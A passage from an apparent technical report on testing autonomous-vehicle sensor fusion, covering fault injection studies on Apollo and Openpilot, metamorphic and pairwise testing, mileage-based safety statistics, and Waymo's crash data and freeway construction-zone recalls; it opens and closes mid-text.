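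Closed-loop tests have weaknesses too. They take hours, and their results vary from run to run and depend on how realistic the simulator is. Wang and colleagues also cite a planner that scored 65.9 or 73.9 on Bench2Drive, depending on how the scoring rules treated slow driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends supporting any claim about a planner with at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test.

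### Why fixed benchmarks are worth keeping

A fixed benchmark tests every team's software on the same cases, and a team can repeat it exactly after each change. If version 12 misses a cyclist that version 11 detected, the cause is in the software, because nothing else has changed. Drives through a city don't allow this comparison because no two are the same. Fixed benchmarks are also inexpensive enough to run every day.

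Test rankings seem more reliable than test scores. The four planners in the NAVSIM study ranked in the same order on both splits, and the ranking of the map-drawing networks also stayed largely the same. *DriveE2E* (2025) reports weaker agreement between rankings from recorded and closed-loop tests. The planner with the smallest error on recordings did not drive best in the simulator, but the one with the largest error drove worst.

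These comparisons involve few methods, and the gaps between the methods can change even if their order does not. On unfamiliar streets, DrivoR's lead over DiffusionDrive grew from 5.7 to 8.3 points, while DiffusionDrive's lead over Latent TransFuser shrank from 6.4 to 4.2. A benchmark can therefore help a team choose between designs, but a score of 93 does not mean the car will handle 93 percent of real situations safely.

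Poh and colleagues recommend keeping the original NAVSIM test and reporting the score for separate areas alongside its score. This keeps results comparable with older work and shows how much of an improvement depends on familiar streets. A company can add a private test set from new places, run it only before a release, and replace it once engineers have used its results to fix the network.

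## Tests that deliberately break or contradict sensors

Test recordings usually come from cars with working sensors, so even a private test set from new places seldom includes data from a frozen camera or a lidar that has turned in its mounting. Engineers can create such cases through fault injection, deliberately corrupting, delaying or removing sensor data or components to see how the whole system behaves. This tests fusion directly because the engineers control when the sensors disagree and which of them is right.

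### A catalogue of sensor faults

In November 2026, Possenti and colleagues sorted the known faults of cameras, lidar and radar into five categories by cause. They also released software with 94 routines that imitate these faults in recorded data.

| Category | Example | Routines |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | An ageing laser shortens the lidar's range | 26 |
| Environmental | Mud covers part of a camera's lens | 34 |
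| Calibration | Vibration turns a sensor in its mounting | 9 |
| Software | The sensor's built-in software delivers frames late or in the wrong order | 16 |
| Combined | A cracked lens lets in moisture, which condenses inside | 9 |

The number of routines reflects what researchers have studied, not how often each fault occurs. For instance, only three of the hardware routines concern radar, and the researchers note that radar hardware faults are poorly documented.

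Software faults can be hard to recognise because the data may look normal. A late camera frame, for example, is a sharp picture of the road as it was a moment ago. The routines delay camera frames by 0.1 to 0.8 seconds, and a car at 20 m/s travels 16 m during the longest delay.

Combined faults can also resemble ordinary traffic scenes. For example, if a lidar's scanning mechanism is unsteady and the car enters fog, the blind spots in the lidar data shift from frame to frame. The researchers derived this category by combining single faults, so it describes possible failures without showing how often they occur.

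### Why a miscalibrated sensor can look healthy

If a pothole turns a roof-mounted lidar by two degrees, the lidar still delivers frames on time, with the usual number of points and the usual noise. A car 40 m ahead appears 1.4 m too far to one side, but it keeps its shape and moves smoothly. A track built from the lidar alone shows nothing unusual, because the error is in the software's record of which way the sensor points.

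Giving more weight to the sensor with better-looking data does not help, since the data from both look fine. The fusion software may average two positions that are 1.4 m apart, or treat them as two separate objects.

Software can find the error by comparing sensors over many objects. Suppose the directions from the camera and the lidar normally differ by a random 0.5 degrees per object. A drift of 0.3 degrees is too small to detect from one object, but averaging over 100 independent objects reduces the typical random error to 0.05 degrees, which makes the drift detectable. The comparison does not show which sensor has moved. It also misses the error if both sensors are mounted on one bracket and turn together, which is a common-cause failure.

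### Fault injection step by step

Suppose engineers want to know how a car copes with late lidar data. They could proceed as follows:

1. They choose a scenario, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of a car travelling at 12 m/s, and run it without a fault. The car stops 8 m short of her. If it had hit her, the scenario would be useless for this test.
2. They delay the lidar data by 0.5 seconds but mark it as new, so that the fusion software treats old positions as current.
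3. They run the whole system again, including planning and braking, with everything else unchanged.
4. They compare the two runs. The car now begins to brake 6 m later and stops only 2 m short of the pedestrian.

A test that counted only collisions would record a pass, even though the fault removed three quarters of the safety margin. If the engineers repeated the test with longer delays, they would find that the car hits the pedestrian once the delay exceeds about 0.67 seconds. They should also record whether the system detected the fault, because a car that detects late data can slow down before anyone steps into the road.

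The timing of a fault can matter as much as its size, as it did on Qantas flight 72. In tests, engineers should therefore vary when a fault begins, how long it lasts and how soon it returns.

A test must be closed-loop to show how the car reacts to corrupted sensor data. Possenti's software corrupts recorded drives, so it shows only how the perception output changes.

### What happened when researchers broke Apollo's sensors

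In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) injected faults into Apollo, Baidu's driving software, which fuses camera and lidar data. Their tool, FADE, models 16 camera faults and eight lidar faults.

The researchers tested each fault in 100 simulated scenarios and repeated the whole experiment ten times. They used only scenarios that Apollo completed safely with working sensors. A violation could be a collision, speeding, running a red light, obstructing other traffic, or failing to reach the destination that the fault-free car reached.

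FADE also searches for harmful versions of each fault. It starts with a few random versions, such as different patterns of raindrops on the lens. It keeps those that bring the car closest to a collision or push it furthest from its original path, then mixes and alters them to make the next set. The researchers counted a fault as causing violations in a scenario only if more than five of its versions did so.

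| Fault | Average violations in 100 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mist on the camera lens | 0.2 |
| Camera turned in its mounting | 0.6 |
| Raindrops on the camera lens | 10.2 |
| Strong light into the camera | 28.1 |
| Broken camera lens | 34.2 |
| Noise from the lidar's circuits | 51.0 |
| Strong light into the lidar | 65.7 |
| Lidar turned in its mounting | 95.0 |

The least harmful lidar fault caused more violations than the most harmful camera fault. Tian and colleagues explain that Apollo relies on lidar to locate obstacles, while the camera mainly helps to identify them. Apollo could therefore correct for a rotated camera but not a rotated lidar. A colour error in the camera caused problems mainly at traffic lights, where Apollo mistook green for red or yellow for green.

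The figure of 95 means that the search found a harmful version of the turned-lidar fault in about 95 of 100 scenarios, not that a turned lidar has a 95% chance of causing a violation on the road. The result also depends on which versions the search may try. Rain on both sensors caused 38.7 violations, but covering the lidar with rain, snow, mist or mud caused 85.8 without any camera fault. Allowing milder lidar faults or more severe camera faults could change the comparison between the two sensors.

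The researchers then reproduced some violations with a real car running Apollo, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. They covered parts of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, turned or moved the lidar, and shone a powerful torch at both sensors. The violations recurred in 60 to 62 percent of the tests with camera faults, 80 to 82 percent of those with lidar faults, and 92 percent of those with strong light.

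This is good evidence that the simulated faults resemble real ones. But the researchers chose only faults that had caused many violations in simulation, so they did not check whether faults that seemed harmless in simulation are also harmless on a road.

FADE tests whether a car tolerates a fault, so a failed test does not necessarily mean that the car's fusion method is to blame. If a turned lidar reports wrong positions and the camera cannot measure distance, even good fusion software may have no correct distance to choose.

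### Injecting a false perception directly

Engineers can also leave the sensor data unchanged and alter the list of objects the software produces from it. They can delete a pedestrian, add a car that does not exist, change a label or move an object sideways. They don't need to know what would cause the error, so they can test how the system responds to failures that aren't in any catalogue of sensor faults.

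In *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used this method to create failures in Autoware, an open-source driving system. They injected four kinds of error (missing, non-existent, misclassified and misplaced objects) into the outputs of individual software modules. They made 12 groups of failures, each with 100 scenarios.

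Where engineers inject a fault determines what the test covers. If they delete a pedestrian from the camera's object list but leave her in the lidar's, they test how the fusion software resolves the conflict. If they delete her from the final list that fusion produces, they test only prediction and planning.

A test with deliberately inconsistent labels could have exposed a flaw in Uber's software before the Tempe crash. Engineers could have switched a simulated pedestrian's label back and forth between "vehicle" and "other", without having to find an image that confused the network, and checked whether the software's predicted path still matched her motion.

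The method's weakness is that it can create errors no real perception system would make. Deleting a bus 5 m ahead for ten seconds will make almost any car crash, but that result is of little use unless something could plausibly hide the bus for that long.

### Why a simulated crash does not prove that fusion failed

A simulated car that crashes after engineers blur its camera image might have crashed without the blur, because the programs in a simulation can exchange messages with slightly different delays on each run.

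Engineers may test the effect of blur by running a difficult scenario once with clean sensor input and once with blurred input. If the car crashes in 10 percent of runs with or without blur, a pair of runs will show a safe clean run and a crash with blur 9 percent of the time. Over 100 such scenarios, the engineers would wrongly blame the blur about nine times. They can avoid this by repeating both runs or by making the simulation exactly repeatable.

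Even if the blur had a real effect, that would not show that fusion was at fault, because both sensors' detectors may have missed the obstacle, or the planner may have responded badly to a correct warning. To test fusion, engineers have to change the fusion method and keep everything else the same.

### Replaying a crash with different fusion

In the Openpilot experiments described earlier, Zhong and colleagues' tool, FusED, replayed each crash with a method that always picked the best single sensor.

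The researchers made the replay exact by having the simulator and Openpilot wait for each other at every step. This removed the communication delay, so the test cannot find fusion failures caused by it.

FusED searches for candidate crashes in a similar way to FADE, but with undamaged sensors. It varies the traffic, weather and lighting, and favours scenarios in which the fused output is far from the truth while at least one sensor's output is close to it. Each search ran 500 simulations of up to 20 simulated seconds. FusED found 23 to 65 percent more fusion errors than the best alternative, although the researchers repeated each search only three times.

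Three of the crashes show different ways for fusion to go wrong:

- A car ahead collided with another and blocked the road. The radar located it accurately, but the camera's confidence was 49.9 percent, just below Openpilot's threshold of 50, so the software ignored both readings.
- The camera overestimated the distance to the car ahead. The software matched this estimate to a radar reading of a different vehicle in the next lane, and braked too slowly.
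- A second fusion method, based on a Kalman filter, considered only vehicles already in the car's lane. It therefore ignored an accurate radar reading of a police car that was cutting in.

As a fix, the researchers suggest combining the radar's readings with the camera's and tracking vehicles that are about to cut in. If Openpilot always trusted the radar, it could mistake a slow vehicle in the next lane for one in its own and never pass it.

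The replay shows that a better choice between the sensors would have prevented the crash, but not that any real fusion method could have made that choice, because the replacement method knows the true positions. The total of more than 150 errors does not measure how often Openpilot crashes on the road, since the search was designed to find crashes. The researchers tested one version of the software on two simulated roads.

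### Finding the module responsible

A perception system may have ten or more modules, including several detectors, merging steps and a tracker. Wang and colleagues' method extends replacement to all of them. When the system misses an object, the method replaces one module's output with the correct answer and reruns the scenario. If the object appears in the final output, the fault lay in that module or in one that feeds it.

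Testing every combination of modules would take too long, so the method begins where two branches merge. It corrects one branch and checks whether the merged result improves, which often rules out a whole branch. It then splits the remaining chain of modules in half and repeats. It continues after finding one fault because several modules can be wrong at the same time.

In one case, Apollo failed to report a pedestrian even though the lidar data clearly showed two. When the researchers corrected the camera detector's output, the fusion module discarded the corrected detection. The pedestrian appeared only after they corrected both modules. A developer who tested and repaired only the detector would have left the fault in the fusion module.

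The method can also rule out perception as the cause of a failure. In another case, Autoware stopped in front of an uphill ramp as if it were an obstacle, and correcting the object-recognition output did not change this. Further analysis showed that the planner was also reading unfiltered lidar points, some of them from the ramp.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven groups of real faults that developers had reported for Autoware. They scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that is high only if a method finds most of the faulty modules and seldom flags a working one. Their method averaged 95.4, compared with 75.0 for the best alternative. Each diagnosis took about three reruns and less than five minutes.

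The score of 95.4 is high partly because the researchers compared each answer only with the chain of faults it matched best. Some failures have several independent chains, and repairing any one of them may be enough. When the researchers averaged over all the correct chains instead, the score for the system that fuses camera and lidar fell from 97.5 to 65.4. Failures with several injected faults were also harder to diagnose, with an average score of 88.6 under the more generous best-match rule.

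The method needs a failure that engineers can reproduce and a correct output for every module it replaces. A simulator supplies these outputs, but after a real crash someone would have to reconstruct them from logs. The method also suits late fusion better than intermediate fusion, because people can correct a list of objects but don't know what the correct features would be.

### Harmless changes that should not alter the answer

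All of these methods need the true positions of objects, which are expensive to establish for real recordings. A metamorphic test avoids this by making a change with a predictable effect and comparing the outputs before and after. For a fusion system, engineers could check that:

- moving every sensor's clock forward by the same amount leaves the estimated positions unchanged;
- turning the lidar data by two degrees and correcting the calibration record to match has no effect;
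- adding a parked car behind the vehicle does not remove a pedestrian in front of it.

In *Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars* (2019), Zhou and Sun tested Apollo's lidar software by adding random points outside the area in which it looks for obstacles. The extra points should not have affected its results, but the software lost at least one obstacle in 2.7 percent of 1,000 frames with ten extra points, and in 33.5 percent with 1,000. A lidar frame of this kind has more than 100,000 points, so even 1,000 extra points increased the total by less than 1 percent.

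Scene changes in a fusion test have to be consistent across sensors. Wang and colleagues cite MultiTest, which inserts realistic objects into both the camera image and the lidar data. An object inserted into only one would simulate a sensor fault rather than a change in the scene.

A metamorphic test cannot detect an error that is the same before and after the input is changed. Software that misses a pedestrian in both cases passes the test. Engineers also have to decide how much the output may change, because a 2 cm shift in a pedestrian's detected position is usually harmless.

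### Testing combinations

Faults may cause harm only in certain conditions. If a team varies the light, the weather, the object ahead, the state of the camera and the state of the lidar, with four settings for each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations.

Pairwise testing covers every combination of settings for each pair of factors at least once. The five factors form ten pairs, each with 16 combinations, for a total of 160. Each test covers ten of these, so the team needs at least 16 tests. The arrangement below achieves this minimum. Each cell is one test and gives the object, the camera's state and the lidar's state.

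| | Day | Dusk | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Car, normal, normal | Pedestrian, dirty, turned | Cyclist, frozen, weak | Animal, late, late |
| Rain | Pedestrian, frozen, late | Car, late, weak | Animal, normal, turned | Cyclist, dirty, normal |
| Fog | Cyclist, late, turned | Animal, frozen, normal | Car, dirty, late | Pedestrian, normal, weak |
| Snow | Animal, dirty, weak | Cyclist, normal, late | Pedestrian, late, normal | Car, frozen, turned |

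The 16 tests cover 160 of the 640 possible combinations of three settings, or a quarter. They include a pedestrian at night, a dirty camera at night and a pedestrian with a dirty camera, but never all three conditions together. If the car fails only in that case, the team will not find out. Covering all 640 combinations would take 64 tests, still far fewer than the full 1,024.

*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) offers some support for testing pairs. In the four kinds of conventional software it studied, one or two settings were enough to trigger 70 to 97 percent of failures. Neural networks may behave differently, because their output can depend on many small features of an image at once.

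Pairwise tests also cover only the factors and settings on the list. If "late" is a single setting, the tests can miss a failure that requires a delay of exactly 1.2 seconds. Teams can add known dangerous combinations by hand and use a search like FADE's to vary the exact values.

### The dispute over neuron coverage

Engineers often measure how much of an ordinary program's code their tests run. Neuron coverage, a similar measure for neural networks, is the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. If a test set activates 8,000 of a network's 10,000 units, its coverage is 80 percent.

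Supporters of neuron coverage argue that units no test has activated may hold untested behaviour. Pei, Cao and colleagues introduced the measure in *DeepXplore* (2017), which searched for inputs that both activated new units and made similar networks give different outputs. It found thousands of errors, including steering decisions that would have sent a car into a guard rail. *DeepTest* (2018) used neuron coverage to guide image changes such as blur, fog and rain, and found thousands of errors in three steering networks.

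These studies show that a search guided partly by coverage can find errors. They are weaker evidence that coverage measures the quality of a test set, because the disagreements between networks and the changes to the images could have exposed many of the errors without coverage.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated test sets with different levels of neuron coverage. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural images and a bias towards certain output classes. The defects came from deliberately altered images, so the results may not fully apply to dirty lenses or misaligned sensors.

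The evidence against using coverage as a target is stronger, in part because the 2020 study varied coverage directly. Another weakness for fusion systems is that a test set could activate every unit in the camera and lidar branches without including a case in which the two sensors disagree. Coverage may still help a search find unusual inputs, but high coverage is not a good reason to stop testing.

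### How realistic the faults are and what the tests cost

Simulated faults usually imitate a fault's effect on the data without modelling its physics. In Possenti's fog routine, the strength of a lidar return falls as e^(−2σr), where r is the distance and σ describes the density of the fog. The exponent includes a factor of 2 because the light crosses the fog twice. If σ is 0.03 per metre, a return from 50 m away keeps 5 percent of its strength. The researchers chose this formula to make the fog progressively worse, and do not present it as an accurate model of how far a lidar can detect objects in fog.

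They also did not calibrate their four severity levels against damaged sensors. A "severe" camera fault may therefore be much rarer or milder than a "severe" radar fault. The researchers advise using the results to measure how sensitive a system is to a fault, not how safe it is.

Engineers could check whether a simulated fault is realistic by driving the same route in clear weather and in fog. They would add simulated fog to the clear recording, then compare the distance at which the software first detects each parked car in simulated and real fog. If simulated fog cuts this distance from 120 m to 80 m but real fog of the same density cuts it to 50 m, the simulation is too mild. To check simulated hardware faults, they could mount a cracked lens or an aged laser on a test car.

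Testing single faults takes a practical amount of computing time. Running 94 faults at four severities in 100 scenarios requires 37,600 simulations. At 30 seconds each, these would take one computer 13 days, or 100 computers about three hours. Testing every pair of the 94 faults in the same scenarios, at one severity each, would take one computer about 152 days.

A guided search can shorten testing further. In *ML-Based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Jha, Banerjee and colleagues used a model of the vehicle's behaviour to predict which faults would be dangerous. They found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours, while several weeks of random injection found none. A guided search may miss dangers that its model does not predict, so some random tests are still worth running.

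Tests with real cars are much slower, because people have to set up each run and keep the site safe. Tian and colleagues reproduced only five kinds of fault on their car, partly to avoid damaging the sensors. A team with a limited budget could run most faults in simulation and stage the most harmful ones on a closed track. It should also stage a random sample of the faults that seemed harmless in simulation, because otherwise it would not notice if the simulator understated their effects.

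## What millions of miles and repeated recalls show about testing

Simulators and test tracks cover only the faults and situations that engineers choose, so companies also cite the distance their cars have driven on public roads, where unplanned situations arise, as evidence of safety. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and the company reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Software with that record can still have a recurring fault, and five months later Waymo recalled 4,488 cars because they kept driving into closed freeway lanes.

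### How many miles without a failure

If failures occur independently and at a constant average rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is

P(no failures) = e^(−rn)

The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which a record this clean would occur only 5 percent of the time. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

upper limit on r ≈ 3/n

The figure of 299 failure-free cases for a 99 percent target, given earlier, comes from the same reasoning.

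Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, applied this rule to cars in *Driving to Safety*. Traffic crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. A company would need to drive its automated cars about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they do no worse. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph, and longer if anyone died during the test.

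| Deaths during the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

Large safety improvements take fewer test miles to demonstrate than small ones. If the cars cause 80 percent fewer deaths than human drivers, a test of about 580 million miles has more than an 80 percent chance of showing that they are safer. If they cause 20 percent fewer, the test would need more than 10 billion miles.

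Researchers can get an answer sooner by counting injuries, which are far more common than deaths. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so about 800,000 miles without one would be enough. But a car that rarely causes minor injuries could still be unusually prone to fatal crashes.

### Why new software and new roads weaken the evidence

The rule assumes that the same system keeps driving in the same conditions, but companies regularly change both. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts three main software versions in Waymo's cars between June 2025 and April 2026. It estimates that the cars drove about 116 million miles in four cities during that time, an average of 39 million per version. Even if a version drove that far without a death, its true rate could be as high as 7.7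 deaths per 100 million miles, seven times the human rate.

Miles driven with older versions still provide some evidence about a new release, because much of the software carries over, but how much depends on what changed. A new release can be slightly better in almost every situation and much worse in one, as happened with Waymo's cars around school buses.

New roads raise a similar problem. In November 2025 Waymo began offering freeway rides to some riders, according to ABC11's *Waymo self-driving cars to hit Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay Area* (2025). Years of city driving are good evidence that a car can detect pedestrians, but they include few closures marked by cones on a high-speed road. If a fleet drove 200 million miles in cities and 2 million on freeways without a death, the upper limit on its death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles in cities and 150 on freeways. Adding the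 two distances would hide how little the company knows about freeways.

### Waymo's crash comparison

On its safety page, Waymo compares its crashes per million miles in five metropolitan areas with those of human drivers in the same places.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
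| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The intervals in the last column are calculated from the crash counts that Waymo's figures imply, about 3, 183 and 80. The intervals leave out uncertainty in the human rates, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

The human rates come from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts them to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74 percent.

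Waymo includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. It leaves out those in which nothing touched its car, because police records don't include untouched vehicles either. This keeps the two sets of data comparable, but it would omit a crash in which a cyclist fell while swerving to avoid a Waymo car.

The figures for single cities need more caution. Waymo reports 100 percent fewer serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none there. In Los Angeles, zero such crashes in 67.1 million miles gives an upper limit of 0.045 per million miles on the true rate, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, zero in 8.6 million miles gives an upper limit of 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22, so the Atlanta record is compatible with no improvement.

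### Criticisms of the comparison

Waymo has an interest in the result, but it uses crash reports that it must file with NHTSA and publishes the data for others to check. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites an independent analysis by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which also found that driverless Waymo cars crashed less than human drivers, with 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes. That analysis counted a broader range of crashes, so its figure can't be compared directly with Waymo's 82 percent.

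Jang's own study examines what kinds of crashes automated cars have, which requires no mileage data. In rear-end crashes above a severity threshold, the automated car struck the other vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times it was struck. Human-driven cars strike and are struck equally often. This fits Waymo's data, in which injury crashes at intersections fell by 96 percent but front-to-rear injury crashes by only 48 percent, since even a carefully driven car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

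In the same study, a language model read the crash descriptions, which companies write themselves. It identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded contact points showed that it was. Researchers who rely on the descriptions may therefore underestimate how often these cars are at fault.

Empty cars also affect the comparison. About half of the driverless cars in Jang's crashes had no passengers, whereas a human-driven car always has someone inside who can get hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42 percent of the gap in how often crashes of automated and human-driven cars injure someone. If every Waymo car had carried a passenger and Waymo's injury rate had risen in proportion to Jang's figures, it would be about 1.04 per million miles, still 72 percent below the human rate. This is only a rough check, because Jang's sample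 includes other companies and ends in 2024.

The benchmark is also an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers. A sober driver in a modern car would be harder to beat. Analysts cited in Quartz (2026) also note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

None of these criticisms seems large enough to explain the whole gap, so Waymo's cars very probably have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, because at the national rate human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271 million miles, too few for a precise comparison. The data also provide no evidence that the cars are safer on freeways, because the benchmark leaves freeways out.

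### How a rare failure hides in a low crash rate

A car might always mishandle a situation that it encounters once every million miles. If one in 50 of these errors injures someone, a fleet that drives 271 million miles would make the error 271 times and have about five injury crashes as a result. This would raise Waymo's injury rate from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles, a change far too small to notice when the 95 percent interval runs from 0.58 to 0.78.

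The crash rate is an average over everyone on the road, but the risk from such an error may fall on a small group. A car that drives into roadworks at speed mostly endangers the people working there. Crash rates also leave out the 49 errors in 50 that happen to hurt nobody, which provide most of the evidence that something is wrong.

### Thirteen cars in closed lanes

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of its first construction-zone recall. One Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned freeway construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five did so on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing all six events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had taken measures to improve the cars' awareness of and response to closures.

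On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo took its cars off freeways the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

The filing attributes the entries to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The first is a recognition error and the second is a planning error. The filing does not mention a disagreement between sensors, so there is no basis for calling these fusion failures.

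The 13 entries happened on only three dates, and the cars shared the same software, so the entries are closer to three independent failures than to 13. The two Waymo cars that hit the same towed pickup are a similar case. This makes the record less informative statistically, but it also means the company could prevent repeat entries if one car's entry automatically closed that stretch of road to the rest of the fleet.

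Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, returned to freeways on 25 June and finished the update by 29 June. The new version recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved how it identified planned closures and let its remote staff give more help to a car that had entered one.

### The second recall

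Waymo's cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes from the filing for recall 26E086, which lists eight events between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo changed the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more cars entered lanes marked by cones as closed for construction.

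*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that those three cars were on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, and the company then stopped its freeway rides across the country. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems.

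| | June recall (26E035) | November recall (26E086) |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 3,871 | 4,488 |
| System | Fifth generation | Fifth and sixth generations |
| Entries described | 13, in April and May | 11, from 1 October to 9 November |
| Defect | Failing to recognise construction zones, wrongly putting other hazards first, or both | Failing to recognise closed lanes properly and avoid them |
| Remedy | New software and operating procedures | No freeway driving for now; final remedy in development |

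The November description covers closed lanes in general, and the quoted passages no longer mention other hazards. The public accounts do not show whether the June software fixed the faulty priorities but left a recognition problem, or fixed neither completely.

The June filing limited the recall to vehicles capable of driverless freeway operation, so the absence of Waymo's sixth-generation system was not evidence that the system could handle closed lanes. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* suggested that month that the recall should not affect Waymo's new vans because they used that system. Five months later, the second recall included the sixth-generation system.

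The speed of the November failure also shows how long it takes to verify a fix. Eight entries in 37 days is about one every 4.6 days. Assuming independent entries and a constant amount of freeway driving, Waymo would have needed about 14 days without an entry to be 95 percent confident that the software change had reduced the rate at all, and about 140 days to be as confident of a 90 percent reduction.

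Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company knew of no collisions or injuries from the 11 autumn entries. This is only partly reassuring, because even if all 11 were independent, a record of no collisions is compatible with a collision rate of nearly one in four entries. Waymo has not published how many closures its cars passed correctly, so we cannot tell whether the 11 failures were a tiny share or a large one.

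### Gates, school buses and flooded roads

Waymo's other recalls came from different parts of the software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024. It attributes them to how the cars detected or responded to the barriers. The filing does not mention a fusion failure, although a thin chain could well be visible to one sensor and not to another. Waymo had identified these barriers as an area for improvement before NHTSA began to investigate.

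The school-bus recall shows how a software release can break behaviour that used to be correct. Waymo's cars have a feature that stops them from holding up priority vehicles, such as buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, some cars waited correctly for a school bus, but the software then wrongly classified them as being in the way, and they drove off while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The feature had not caused this problem before the release. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and the filing lists 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

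Waymo validated a software update and installed it on all affected cars by 17 November 2025. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after the update, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports. The later violations could have had other causes, but the update evidently did not end them, even though it had passed Waymo's validation.

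In the flooding case, an unoccupied car reached deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit in April 2026. It detected that the water might be impassable and slowed down but did not stop. As with the utility pole, a test of detection alone would have missed the problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) gives the interim remedy as a narrower operational design domain, with Waymo stopping operations at times and places with a high risk of flooding on fast roads while it developed a permanent fix.

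### Testing by scenario

Waiting for a fleet to encounter rare situations is slow and exposes other people to any failures. In scenario-based testing, engineers instead list the situations a car must handle and test each one. They usually begin with a description in words, such as "cones close the lane beside the car". They then choose what can vary, such as the spacing of the cones, the light and the speed of traffic, and pick exact values for each run.

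The Bay Area entries show why test scenarios should also combine hazards. A car might stay out of a coned-off lane when its own lane is clear, and steer safely around debris when the next lane is open. It could still fail when debris blocks its own lane and cones close the next one, because it must then prioritize one hazard over the other. The filing does not identify the hazards the Waymo cars were avoiding, but its description suggests this kind of conflict.

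Engineers can take test scenarios from old crashes. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software in a simulator. The software avoided all 52 collisions when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent of collisions when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about situations that kill people, but human crashes will not include mistakes that people seldom make, such as stopping correctly for a school bus and then driving off because that seems polite.

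### Tests built from past failures

A regression test checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. Whenever a car fails, engineers can turn the event into a test and run it on every later release. The utility-pole crash, for example, can become a test in which the car pulls over beside an isolated pole.

Such a test guards against the return of a known failure. It would not necessarily have caught the school-bus problem, because the cars had not failed in that way before. To catch it, Waymo would have needed to replay recordings of buses that its cars had handled correctly and check whether the new release would have moved too soon in any of them. A set of 299 varied recordings would have given a 95 percent chance of catching the mistake at least once if the new software made it at one bus stop in 100. Recordings are enough for this test because it only has to check whether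 the software would start to drive off.

Engineers can also make the software pass a test without fixing the underlying problem. If they adjust it until it avoids the exact cones from 18 May, it may still fail with wider gaps or a different truck in the next lane. They should therefore keep some variations of each past failure out of development and use them to test the finished fix.

### Searching for rare crashes in simulation

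A simulator that imitates ordinary traffic wastes most of its time on uneventful driving. If a car crashes in one encounter per million, engineers need about 100 million simulated encounters to estimate that rate to within about 10 percent.

Importance sampling speeds this up by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards. Each crash counts in proportion to how common its situation really is:

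estimated crash rate = average of (1 if the run ends in a crash, otherwise 0) × (real frequency of the situation / frequency in the simulator)

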